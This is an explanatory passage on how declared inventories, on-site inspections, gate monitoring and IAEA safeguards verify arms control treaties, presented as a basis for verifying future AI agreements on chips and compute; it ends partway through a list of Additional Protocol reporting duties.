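# Declared inventories and inspections in arms control, and their use for verifying AI agreements

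## What declarations and inspections are for

Arms control agreements limit or ban weapons, and verification means checking whether the parties comply. In many agreements, each party submits a declaration, a formal report of the items, sites or activities that the agreement covers. Inspectors then visit some of the places in the report and compare it with what they find. *Verifying the Elimination of Nuclear Weapons*, by the former Australian safeguards official Carlson, treats this combination of treaty, declarations and inspections as the common model of existing systems. The United States and Russia used it for years to check each other's long-range nuclear forces, though their inspections had stopped well before their last treaty, New START, expired in February 2026. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, still uses it.

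States verify agreements because they do not trust each other. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) add in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that verification can eventually help to build trust.

### The cycle

Suppose an agreement lets each side keep 100 missiles of a certain kind. The agreement must first define these missiles precisely enough that two hostile teams would count the same objects. Each party then supplies a declared inventory, which is a list of the number, type and location of its treaty-limited items (the objects that the agreement counts or bans). One side might list 100 missiles at 10 bases, ten at each, and update the list as missiles move. The other side's inspectors pick a base, give short notice, travel there and count the missiles. A regular visit to a declared site to check its declaration is called a routine inspection. The parties exchange data on every item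 but check only some of it. Mayhew and colleagues explain that they check enough to have an acceptable probability of catching inaccuracies.

Sometimes the inspectors' count will not match the declaration. An eleventh missile at Base 4 may be a violation, or it may have arrived from Base 7 that morning, with the paperwork a day behind. US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties usually set up a joint commission where the two governments could resolve such questions. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, a 1987 ban on a whole class of US and Soviet missiles, collapsed in 2019, and Mayhew and colleagues blame this in large part on the parties' failure to make full use of its commission.

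The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 briefing for the US Congress, separates the decision about whether the other side is complying from the technical work that precedes it. Monitoring collects data, and analysts sort the data and compare sources. Leaders then evaluate whether the findings amount to a violation and whether the violation matters. This evaluation is essentially political. The evidence almost always leaves some uncertainty, and treaty language can be vague.

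The standard for judging whether verification is good enough has also changed. In the 1970s, US officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration called its standard "effective verification" and wanted to catch smaller violations too, because open cheating does political damage even when the violations are small. Neither standard promised certainty, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the two proved quite similar when officials had to defend an actual treaty before the Senate.

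Declarations let inspectors verify a limit without counting everything it covers. The declared numbers are added up to give the total, and inspectors only spot-check them against what is actually there. Garwin (1990), in *Verification of Limits on Conventional Forces in Europe (CFE)*, considered counting everything instead, while NATO and the Warsaw Pact were negotiating limits on tanks, aircraft and other equipment, some 60,000 items on each side. A full count would need a large permanent staff of inspectors who would rarely have anything to do, and all military movement would have to stop while they counted, which no general would accept. A scheduled count would also show compliance only on the day of the count. During the Vietnam War, some caps on US forces in Southeast Asia were binding only at month's end, and people often flew out shortly beforehand to keep the count under the cap.

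### Why a dishonest declaration still helps

An itemised declaration is useful even though a state that means to cheat will probably lie in it, because the state has to lie about particular places, which inspectors can visit.

A false declaration is easier to disprove when it states how many weapons are at each site. If a state reports only a national total of 100 missiles, an inspector who finds 14 at one base has not contradicted the report, because the other 86 could be anywhere. To disprove the total, inspectors would have to find 101 missiles without counting any of them twice. If the state instead reports ten missiles at each of ten named bases, inspectors who find 14 at Base 4 have contradicted the report in a single visit.

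Finding four surplus missiles at Base 4 shows that the declared number for Base 4 is false, but the state could still say that they came from Base 7 and that its total is within the limit. Identifying each item closes this gap. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, proposed issuing exactly as many tamper-proof tags as the treaty allows weapons. This turns the numerical limit into a ban on untagged weapons, so a single untagged weapon seen anywhere is clear evidence of a violation. Other ways of counting can only suggest that the total is too high. However, somebody still has to see the weapon, and tags cannot fix a vague definition of what the treaty covers.

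The 2002 Moscow Treaty between the United States and Russia had no verification provisions. It capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 2,200 from the last day of 2012, but the two sides never agreed on a definition of the warheads it limited. Each side declared the number it wished to count, and according to the Congressional Research Service, neither could confirm the other's figure. The Bush administration accepted this on the grounds that both countries planned to cut their forces anyway.

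Even bare totals have some use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials*, a 2014 study by some 20 technical and policy experts, defines a baseline declaration as an initial statement of quantities against which other information can be compared and later progress measured. According to the study, a wary state might begin with only three national figures, for warheads, highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, but other states would later want more detail and ways to check it.

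Even a rough official figure can reveal how uncertain outside estimates are. Fetter's *A Comprehensive Transparency Regime For Warheads and Fissile Materials* cites a CIA official's 1992 estimate that the Russian stockpile held 30,000 warheads, plus or minus 5,000. Russia's atomic energy minister later said the stockpile had peaked at 45,000 in 1986, which cast doubt on the American estimate.

A declaration also makes cheating harder, because a state that hides missiles has to keep them away from every site inspectors might visit. Fetter and Garwin point out that if inspectors checked tags at the gates of all known production, test and repair plants, a cheater would need a completely separate secret system for maintenance and testing. That system would take a lot of work to build and staff. A military that can never openly test its hidden missiles also has less reason to rely on them.

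Declarations and inspections create risks even for an honest party. Mayhew and colleagues observe that a current list of missiles and their locations would help an enemy plan a strike. An inspector who looks closely at a weapon may also learn how it works. Negotiators therefore bargain over how much detail the list includes. They also agree on managed access, which lets the host shield secrets while inspectors check compliance.

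### Correctness and completeness

Suppose that the state in the earlier example, with 100 missiles at 10 bases, keeps 5 more in a warehouse that it never declared. Inspectors visit all 10 bases, count without error, and find 10 missiles at each, as declared. The declaration is correct, because everything in it is true, but incomplete, because it omits missiles that the state had to declare.

As long as any hidden missiles stay away from the ten declared bases, even perfect inspections of those bases will provide no information about them. Inspectors could come every week, with better instruments and no notice, and they would still find 100 missiles whether the warehouse was empty or held 50.

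The IAEA also distinguishes between correctness and completeness. In its training material, checking correctness gives assurance that a state has not diverted the nuclear material it declared, and checking completeness gives assurance that it has no undeclared material. The agency historically started with correctness. According to an article in the IAEA Bulletin, inspectors cannot deal effectively with completeness unless the state co-operates closely, but a state with something to hide has the least reason to do so. In 1991 the agency uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, where it had been inspecting declared sites. In 1995 its governing board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify both correctness and completeness, according to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021).

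One way to find a hidden warehouse is a challenge inspection, a visit requested on suspicion, often to a place that was never declared. But Fetter warns that a well-designed plan to hide warheads would give few clues about where to look, and prefers to ask for historical records. If factory records show that a state built 130 missiles and destruction records show that it scrapped 25, then 105 should exist, and a declared list of 100 leaves 5 unexplained. A state can forge old records, but the forgeries have to agree with one another and with whatever foreign intelligence services collected at the time.

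The Nuclear Threat Initiative study found that, in practice, states have relied largely on intelligence to search for undeclared stocks, sometimes backed by a right to request challenge inspections. Verification of US-Soviet treaties also began with intelligence.

### Watching from outside

National technical means are the satellites, sensors and other remote collection systems that a state itself operates and uses to check compliance. The Congressional Research Service lists photographic satellites, radars and electronic surveillance, and says the United States and Russia would operate them with or without a treaty because they supply basic military intelligence.

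The superpowers relied on remote monitoring before they agreed to inspections, because it did not require permission to enter the other country. In the early 1960s Washington and Moscow discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many on-site inspections it would require. Their 1963 treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where remote sensors could detect them, but not underground. The first agreements to limit long-range missiles and missile defences, in 1972, also relied on satellites and other remote sensors, known as national technical means. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or conceal its forces from them.

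This worked because the agreements counted things that a satellite can see. Fetter and Garwin note that missile silos, bombers and missile submarines are hard to hide. By the 1980s both sides were turning to weapons that are easier to hide. Mobile missiles move around the countryside and spend much of their time under cover. Cruise missiles are small, and their nuclear and conventional versions look nearly the same. The INF Treaty was the first agreement to require extensive data exchanges and inspections on US and Soviet territory.

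The Congressional Research Service reports that even with inspections, national technical means such as satellites still supplied most of the information, while declarations and visits confirmed it and added detail. Later treaties required the parties to help, for instance by displaying missiles in the open for a time so that the other side's satellites could observe them. But a government that demands an inspection because of satellite evidence may reveal how much its satellites can detect.

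### Two practices with one vocabulary

"Nuclear verification" covers two activities with different purposes. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) complain that people who borrow from nuclear verification for AI often conflate the two.

Declarations and inspections are used in two kinds of arrangement. In the first, an international body confirms that civilian activity is peaceful. A state without nuclear weapons declares the nuclear material in its power stations, laboratories and fuel plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none of it is going into bombs. The state does not get to inspect anyone in return. In the second, rivals inspect each other's weapons under a treaty they negotiated. The weapons are legal up to the agreed limit, and each side sends its own inspectors and draws its own conclusions.

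The secrets at stake differ accordingly. A nuclear fuel company worries mainly about commercial know-how, while a missile base holds information that could cause its owner to lose a war if it leaked. Mayhew and colleagues say that inspection rules between rivals follow the principle that anything the agreement does not explicitly allow is forbidden. They also say that civilian safeguards check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct, and allow fairly intrusive inspections to do so, while arms control between rivals mainly checks whether the declared forces match their declaration.

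Rivals also care whether a declaration is complete. When the United States negotiated START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, it did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built and feared that some would stay hidden, so the treaty included inspections of suspect sites. For long-range missiles, though, rivals could check much of this with their own satellites. The IAEA has no satellites or spies of its own. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the IAEA as relying on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, together with its own more limited information, to identify undeclared sites.

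### Where AI comes in

Companies train and run AI models on large numbers of specialised processors called AI chips, housed in data centres that supply power, cooling and fast connections. In a training run, thousands of chips work together to produce a model from large amounts of data, and the amount of calculation is called compute. As of December 2026, no international agreement on AI with inspections is in force. Proposals for one borrow from nuclear practice because, as Baker argues, the problems are similar. In both cases, inspectors would have to verify a nationwide inventory of government and corporate equipment with both harmless and dangerous uses, without exposing secrets and against well-resourced opponents. The last two requirements conflict. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a security-policy magazine, every additional measure of assurance about AI may expose strategically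 valuable information, and limiting that exposure leaves doubt.

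## Treaty texts: how rival states inspect each other

Four treaties set out in detail how rival states could inspect each other's forces. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. START I (1991) and New START (2010) limited long-range nuclear forces, meaning land-based intercontinental missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other non-nuclear equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals.

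New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The rules for checking those limits take up far more space, running to hundreds of pages. The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* even specifies that an inspection team could bring ten torches.

### What goes into the database

The parties to each treaty began by exchanging data. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, they gave each other the numbers, locations and technical characteristics of everything it covered. According to the notes in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987), they then updated all the data every six months. CFE parties exchanged unit-by-unit lists once a year.

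New START added much faster notices. *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, gives the example of a missile removed from its launcher for maintenance. Both missile and launcher became "non-deployed", and the owner had five days to report the change. For a new solid-fuelled ICBM, the owner had to give notice 48 hours before the missile left the factory, which helped the other side track it by satellite.

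The parties also had to agree on what counts as one missile. An ICBM stored fully assembled in a launch canister counted as one missile, canister included. The United States kept its missiles in separate stages, so an American first stage counted as a missile by itself.

Warheads were harder to count. START I counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, regardless of how many it actually carried. New START instead counted the re-entry vehicles on each missile. (A re-entry vehicle protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere.) Each re-entry vehicle counted as one warhead even if it held a conventional explosive, so inspectors did not have to establish what was inside. New START still used a fixed count for bombers, one warhead each, because neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day and an actual count would have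 been zero.

Every missile and bomber under New START carried a unique identifier, a permanent number that its owner applied and reported. START I had required these only for mobile ICBMs. Identifiers let an inspector at a storage depot check which missiles were there as well as how many. If the database listed missiles 101 to 108 at the depot and the inspector found 101 to 107 and 215, the declaration would be wrong even though the total was right.

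These numbers gave less protection than the tamper-proof tags that Fetter and Garwin had proposed. Each state applied them with its own technology, and nothing in the annex would have physically stopped it from putting the same number on two missiles. To avoid detection, it would have had to keep inspectors from ever seeing the second missile somewhere the first was not supposed to be.

The database also included a map, called a site diagram, of each place that inspectors could visit. Inspectors' rights ended at the boundary on the diagram, so they could not inspect a building just outside it. The annex required each diagram to be drawn to scale. The boundary had to enclose every structure intended for treaty-limited items and, where possible, follow a fence, road or railway.

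A host might try to exploit this by redrawing the boundary. The annex made sites easy to enlarge but hard to shrink. To exclude a building that was still standing, a party first had to explain how it would make the building too small, or its vehicle doors too narrow, for a missile. The two governments then had to agree on the new boundary and on an inspection of the area to be excluded.

Most inspection rights applied to sites and items listed in these databases. Under the INF Treaty, baseline inspections checked the first full set of data. Each side could also watch the other destroy missiles, and could visit sites the other had closed to confirm that treaty activity there had ended. The treaty also allowed short-notice inspections, 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Inspectors could use these to visit sites already removed from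 the list, which made it harder for a state to declare a base closed and then secretly reopen it.

### A Type One inspection, step by step

Under New START, each side could make ten Type One inspections and eight Type Two inspections each year. Type One inspections took place at bases with deployed weapons. Type Two inspections took place at sites with only non-deployed weapons, such as depots, repair shops and test ranges. Inspectors also used Type Two inspections to confirm that the other side had destroyed or converted weapons as it claimed.

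Before a Type One inspection of a Russian base with missiles in underground silos, the United States gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, without saying where it would go. The team landed at an agreed point of entry, and Russian escorts examined its equipment. Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the type of inspection and the base in writing. Russia then had 24 hours to get the team to the base.

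A day is long enough to move a missile, so the base had to restrict movement and missile work within one hour of being named. Until the team had chosen what to inspect, the base could not send out any missile or mobile launcher, or any container, closed vehicle or covered object large enough to hold one. Its crews could not open a closed silo door or start loading warheads onto missiles or removing them. The annex made an exception for emergencies.

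When the team arrived, the escorts stated how many warheads each deployed missile at the base was carrying. The team leader then chose a missile for a warhead count. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017) notes that inspectors could pick one missile per visit. This is a small sample, but the host had to declare the number of warheads on every missile before it knew which one would be inspected, so preparing a single honest missile for display would not have helped a cheater.

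The inspectors used a satellite receiver supplied by the host to check the silo's coordinates against the declared ones. Once they arrived at the silo, the host could not remove any warhead from the missile. The inspectors stood where the escorts told them to, normally within 50 metres, and watched the silo door open. If a vehicle or container came or went, the escorts had to satisfy them that it held no re-entry vehicle.

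Russia could show inspectors the front end of the missile in the silo, or detach it and drive it to another building. If Russia detached it, each inspector could look into the silo for up to three minutes to confirm that the whole front end had come off. Inspectors looked inside the truck before it was loaded and followed it to the building. They searched the viewing room for spare warheads, then waited outside, watching or sealing the exits, while technicians removed the nose cone and covered the warheads.

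The covers could hide what re-entry vehicles looked like but not how many there were. Inspectors could measure a rigid cover beforehand to check that it was too small to hold two warheads. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to view the covered front end from no more than five metres away and count the warheads. Afterwards the team searched the room again, and the space under the nose cone, in case somebody had hidden a warhead there.

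Under New START, the number of warheads inspectors counted on a missile had to equal the number the escorts had stated for that missile. START I inspectors had checked only that a missile carried no more than the number fixed for its type. If that number was ten, they would have accepted a missile with four warheads, and the same missile with nine a year later. Under New START, finding four warheads on a missile declared with three contradicted the declaration.

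Inspectors could also check declarations that a launcher was empty. They could have a silo opened and look inside, and if they found a missile, they could count its warheads. They also visited the base's maintenance facility, where they read the identifiers on missiles that were out of their silos and looked for any that the host had not declared.

The same approach applied to mobile missiles and submarines, except that they could travel to a separate viewing site. A mobile launcher could drive there, and a submarine could sail there on the surface, with the inspectors keeping it in sight the whole way.

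Inspectors had no cameras of their own. If a building or object puzzled them, they agreed on an angle with the escorts, who took the photograph with a measuring stick in the frame, and both sides signed the prints. The visit ended with a written report. If the team leader thought the escorts had broken the rules, the report could include that complaint and the escorts' reply. Either government could take unsettled questions to the treaty's joint commission, which, according to the State Department (2010), met at least twice a year unless the two sides agreed otherwise.

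### Which doors open

Most buildings on a missile base contain no missiles, and the host may have good reasons to keep foreign officers out of them. The treaties used a building's size to decide whether inspectors could enter it.

New START set a reference size of 19.5 metres long and 1.95 metres in diameter for American inspectors at Russian ICBM bases. A space counted as large enough for a missile if its dimensions reached 97 percent of those figures, or about 18.9 metres by 1.89. The inspectors first measured the door. If it was too small for a missile, they did not enter the building. If it was big enough, they measured the building from outside and went in only if a missile would fit. Inside, they did the same for each closed room.

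Inspections of covered objects worked similarly. The inspectors measured the outside first. If the object was large enough to be a missile, the escorts uncovered part of it, and they uncovered the rest only if the inspectors still could not tell what it was. Once an object had passed, the inspectors could not return to it. INF inspectors could sometimes weigh a closed container instead, to confirm that it held no missile.

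The minimum size of the spaces open to inspection differed between the two countries because the parties based it on the smallest missile each had declared. At American ICBM bases, Russian inspectors could check spaces large enough to hold an object 7.0 metres long and 1.68 metres in diameter, because an American first stage counted as a missile. The United States therefore had to open much smaller spaces than Russia did.

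Size rules work well when everything the treaty limits is big, but a spare warhead fits through an ordinary door, and inspectors looking for missile-sized spaces would miss it. New START avoided the problem by leaving warheads in storage out of its limits. Its inspections could establish how many warheads were on a missile on the day of the inspection, but not how many more Russia or the United States could have loaded later.

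The host controlled equipment as tightly as it controlled access. Inspectors brought tape measures, compasses, seals and pocket calculators. They could not use personal electronics at the site, and escorts could impound any device at the point of entry if they thought it could be used for something unrelated to the inspection.

### Proving that an object is not a warhead

New START did not count the decoys and ballast that missiles can carry next to their warheads. If the escorts declared that an object on a missile's front end was not nuclear, they had to demonstrate this to the inspectors' satisfaction. They could use a neutron detector, since plutonium gives off neutrons.

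The procedure kept the detector away from anything secret. The escorts operated the detector while the inspectors watched. The escorts could either move the object at least 50 metres from the missile's front end or leave it in place and shield the detector from the warheads nearby. The annex gave inspectors no right to measure an object the host acknowledged was a warhead.

Neutrons are always present in the environment, so the test compares the object with the background. The escorts take two background readings and call their average *B*. The comparison number is *B* + 4√*B*, rounded up. The escorts then average two readings of the object. If this average is no higher than the comparison number, both sides accept that the object is not nuclear.

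For example, suppose the background averages 100 counts. Its square root is 10, so the comparison number is 100 + 4 × 10 = 140, and an object that averages 128 counts passes. Counts of this size typically vary at random by about √*B*, or 10 here, so an object that emits no neutrons would very rarely fail by chance. If the background were 400 counts, the margin above it would be 80 instead of 40, which would make it easier for a weak source to pass. The annex normally required a background below 450 counts, which limited how far a host could exploit this.

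An object that failed did not automatically count as a warhead. The inspectors recorded the reading in their report, and the governments had to deal with it afterwards. The procedure depends on the detector giving accurate readings, so the annex devotes pages to seals, storage and test readings.

### The factory gate at Votkinsk

Inspectors who visit only bases cannot find a missile that goes straight from the factory to a hiding place. The INF Treaty closed one such route by stationing inspectors permanently outside a factory.

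The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, a mobile missile with a range of 5,000 km, but allowed the SS-25, a mobile ICBM whose range was above the treaty's upper limit. The Soviet Union assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk, and one of the SS-25's stages looked like a stage of the SS-20 from the outside. A closed canister leaving the plant might have held either missile, and satellite images could not have shown which.

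Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States could monitor the gates of any Soviet plant that made a permitted ground-launched ballistic missile with a stage outwardly similar to one on a banned missile, for up to 13 years. The Soviet Union received a similar right at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing missile.

Up to 30 inspectors could live at each site. They checked vehicles leaving the factory that were large enough to carry a banned missile, but did not tour the factory itself. They could use imaging equipment to see inside a canister without damaging it, and could have a canister opened up to eight times a year. They could travel up to 50 km from the site, but only for leisure and with their escorts' permission.

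Inspectors could also confuse the two missiles at bases, where they saw closed canisters that the host declared to contain SS-25s. The INF rules let them use radiation detectors on the outside of the canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the two gave different readings. This use of detectors was more intrusive than what New START allowed, because the readings came from real warheads.

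Gate monitoring covers everything that leaves one plant, whereas visits to bases only sample what the other side has deployed. But gate monitoring cannot detect what leaves a second, undeclared plant. Under START I, American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk to monitor mobile ICBMs until the treaty expired in December 2009. New START did not restore this monitoring.

### Inspecting places that nobody declared

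The INF Treaty and New START did not give inspectors the right to enter sites that had never been declared. The CFE Treaty did, with a large exception.

CFE's ordinary inspections covered declared sites, such as barracks and depots. The more military units and depots a country declared, the more inspections it had to accept. In the treaty's long-run phase, the annual quota was 15 percent of the declared total, so a country that declared 200 units and depots had to accept 30 inspections a year. The host could not refuse an inspection, but it could close off spaces with entrances less than two metres wide, since a tank would not fit through, and it could mark other places as sensitive. It had to state whether those sensitive places contained equipment limited by the treaty.

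Challenge inspections had a smaller quota. The inspecting state could choose an area of up to 65 square kilometres, with no two points more than 16 kilometres apart, almost anywhere in the territory that the treaty covered. It did not need to know which building it was looking for. The host could refuse, but it then had to give "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no equipment limited by the treaty.

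The right to refuse makes sense from the host's side. The host chooses which sites to declare and can prepare them for visitors, but an area of 65 square kilometres might include an intelligence headquarters, a nuclear weapons depot or a private factory, none of which has anything to do with tanks. Few governments would sign a treaty that let a rival enter any of these on request.

But a state that is hiding tanks could use the same right to refuse, and its refusal would look just like an honest state's refusal to open an intelligence headquarters. The inspecting state would still learn where to point its satellites, and repeated refusals would attract suspicion, but it would not have proof. At declared sites, by contrast, a refusal was itself a breach of the treaty.

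### Did New START drop too much?

When the US Senate debated New START in 2010, the treaty's less extensive inspection rules were a central issue. According to the Congressional Research Service, some critics doubted that the United States would learn enough to catch Russian violations, while others worried that Russia would learn too much about American forces. The table shows the main changes to the rules.

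| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections a year | 28 | 18 |
| Warheads counted on a missile | Fixed number for its type | Number actually on it |
| Unique identifiers | Mobile ICBMs only | All missiles and bombers |
| New mobile missiles leaving the factory | Inspectors at the gate | 48 hours' notice from the owner |
| Flight-test data | From nearly all tests | From up to five launches a year |

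The critics could also point to other losses. When mobile missiles left their bases for an exercise, START I let the other side inspect up to 40 percent of those bases afterward, chosen at random. New START had no comparable provision. It also gave the host 24 hours to bring inspectors to a site after they named it, compared with nine hours under the INF Treaty. Before New START existed, Senator Jon Kyl warned that the end of START I would deprive the United States of a significant source of information about Russian forces.

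Defenders answered that the number of visits was misleading. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that each Type One inspection combined two START I inspections, one to check the data for a base and one to count warheads. By this count, ten Type One inspections equal 20 START I inspections, and the eight Type Two inspections bring the total back to 28. It also notes that Russia had far fewer sites left to inspect.

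New START did allow about as many separate checks as before, but the paired checks took place at the same base, so inspectors could visit fewer places in a year. How much that matters depends on how many sites had closed.

New START was also stricter in some ways. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it was the first arms control treaty under which the parties reported the number of warheads on each deployed missile or bomber. Declarations were therefore easier to disprove than under START I. A party that secretly added one warhead to one missile risked exposure, which it would not have under the old counting rules.

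The critics had a better case on hidden production. An inspector at the gate sees a missile whether or not its owner wants to report it, but a state that meant to hide a missile would not send the 48-hour notice. Satellites might still spot the shipment, but they are less reliable than a permanent team at the only exit.

How serious this was depends on what the treaty limited. New START did not cap missiles in storage, but it tracked them so that each side could check they were not deployed. An undeclared missile in a warehouse would have made Russia's declaration false without breaking any of the three limits, and to use it Russia would also have needed a launcher, which the treaty did limit. The Congressional Research Service similarly traces many changes in inspection rules to changes in what the two treaties restricted. A critic could reply that hidden missiles would let Russia reload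 its mobile launchers in a war. Defenders of the treaty had to accept that risk or rely on intelligence to deal with it.

### What the wording leaves open

The texts are much more precise about what inspectors may do than about what happens if they find something wrong. Under New START, escorts had to show certain things "to the satisfaction of inspectors", but no neutral body decided whether the inspectors were right to be dissatisfied. If a team counted four warheads on a missile declared with three, it would write the number in its report and the two governments would discuss it, but nothing in the inspection rules could force either government to back down.

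An inspection quota is also only a maximum. New START allowed 18 inspections a year, but the treaty text does not show how many took place, whether escorts co-operated, or whether a tired team in bad weather would have noticed a badly fitted cover.

Inspection rights can also expire before the ban they are supposed to check. The INF Treaty permanently banned the missiles it covered, but its inspections ended after 13 years, in 2001. By the time the United States accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, neither side had a treaty right to send inspectors. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), so the ban went without inspections for its last 18 years.

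## Treaty texts: how international inspectorates work

The IAEA in Vienna and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague run worldwide inspection systems. Unlike New START, both systems have a neutral body that can settle disputes between inspectors and their escorts. The OPCW checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans chemical weapons for its 193 parties. Both organisations employ their own inspectors and report to a council of member states, called the Board of Governors at the IAEA and the Executive Council at the OPCW.

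### Accounting for nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires its members without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The template for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Agreements based on it are called "comprehensive" because they cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. According to an IAEA conference paper, an older type covered only specified facilities or materials.

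The state first describes each new plant to the IAEA. Before nuclear material enters, it reports what the plant is for, how much it can process, how material will flow through it and how the operator will measure that material. Inspectors may visit to check that the building matches the description. If a drawing is too sensitive to send to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, the state can let IAEA staff read it on the premises instead.

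The IAEA uses this design information to divide each plant into "material balance areas", zones where the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. It also selects "strategic points", where measurements, seals and cameras together should give enough information to keep track of the material. If one step is a trade secret, the state can ask for a separate balance area around it, so that inspectors can check what goes in and comes out without watching the step itself.

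Next, the state accounts for its nuclear material. It sends an initial report on all of it, then reports changes within 30 days of the end of each month. From time to time, the operator measures all the nuclear material in the plant, and the state reports the result.

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg. Its books should show 1,020 kg. The operator then measures the stock and finds 1,017 kg. The IAEA calls the missing 3 kg "material unaccounted for". Somebody may have stolen it, but powder also sticks to the inside of pipes, and every scale has some error. The IAEA's formal conclusion for each balance area is the amount unaccounted for, with its margin of error. If the margin were 5 kg either way, a 3 kg gap would not be evidence of theft, but inspectors could not use the books to rule out a 3 kg theft. Missile inspectors did not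 have this problem, because missiles can be counted exactly.

Accounts are harder to falsify when a second party keeps its own records. A shipment between two plants appears in both plants' books, and the state has to report any difference between what the sender recorded and what the receiver measured.

The accounts do not cover all nuclear material. Safeguards do not apply to mining or ore processing. A state can also withdraw material for a military use other than weapons, such as fuel for submarine reactors. It must tell the IAEA how much it has withdrawn and promise not to make explosives with it, but the IAEA gets no access to classified information about the military activity. Safeguards resume when the material returns to civilian use.

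### Where routine inspectors may go

On a routine inspection, IAEA inspectors may read the plant's records and visit the strategic points, but they have no right to enter other buildings. They may take their own measurements and obtain duplicate samples. They may not operate the plant or give orders to its staff, so they have to ask if they want a valve opened. The state can send escorts with them and can reject individual inspectors before they are assigned to it, though the Board may consider repeated rejections.

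The IAEA usually gives a week's notice, but only 24 hours for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent. (Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium at 3 to 5 percent, and bombs typically use about 90 percent.) The IAEA may also make some routine visits without notice.

The template also caps the inspectors' time. For a plant with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, the yearly maximum is 30 × √*E* person-days, where *E* is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". Plutonium counts at full weight in this unit, and uranium counts for less the lower its enrichment. If *E* is 400, the cap is 30 × 20 = 600 person-days. Quadrupling *E* only doubles the cap. The cap for such a plant is always at least 450 person-days, compared with 50 for a reactor.

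Seals and cameras partly make up for inspectors' absence between visits. Inspectors can count the fuel in a container, close it with a numbered seal, and check the seal on the next visit instead of measuring everything again. Cameras record places such as storage ponds. This gives inspectors continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that an earlier count still holds. The IAEA can fit seals only where the state has agreed to them. In 2025 the agency verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

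If the IAEA decides that the state's information and routine visits are not enough, it can ask for a special inspection. Special inspections can cover places and information beyond the strategic points, including, in principle, a site the state never declared. But the IAEA and the state must consult first, and inspectors need the state's agreement to enter. If the state objects, as North Korea did in 1993, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration. In an urgent case, the Board can call on the state to act without waiting for the arbitrators. By the time inspectors get in, the state has had plenty of warning and may have moved whatever they wanted to see.

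Under a comprehensive agreement, inspectors are therefore much better able to detect undeclared material at declared plants than at secret ones. They can check whether declared material is still there and, to some extent, whether a declared plant has handled material missing from its books. The IAEA has the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all the material in the country, including any that the state has not declared, but inspectors cannot search for undeclared material during routine inspections. If a state runs a secret plant on secretly mined uranium, the accounts of its declared plant can still balance.

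Mayhew and colleagues note that a US report had warned of this weakness in March 1946, stating that inspections would not be an adequate safeguard if national governments otherwise remained free to develop atomic energy as they wished.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the Board began to strengthen safeguards. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1997) describes how the agency divided its proposals into measures it could take under existing agreements and those that needed new legal authority. A committee with delegates from 61 states negotiated the new powers, and the Board approved them in May 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540).

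The IAEA could take environmental samples at declared plants without the protocol. Enrichment plants release microscopic particles of uranium, which settle on walls and equipment. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the enrichment of the particles. If the operator has declared enrichment up to 5 percent and the laboratory finds particles at 20 percent, the operator may have done something it did not declare, or the particles may have arrived on second-hand equipment. By the end of June 1997 the IAEA had collected baseline samples at eight enrichment plants in five states. It had also sampled 39 hot cells, the shielded rooms where operators handle highly radioactive material by remote control, in 26 states.

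The protocol widened the declaration from nuclear material to the activities around it. A state that accepts it must describe every building on each nuclear site and provide a map. It must also report:

- nuclear fuel research that it funds or controls, even if the research uses no nuclear material
- factories that make certain equipment, such as the rotor tubes of enrichment centrifuges
- uranium mines and their production capacity
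- exports of listed nuclear equipment
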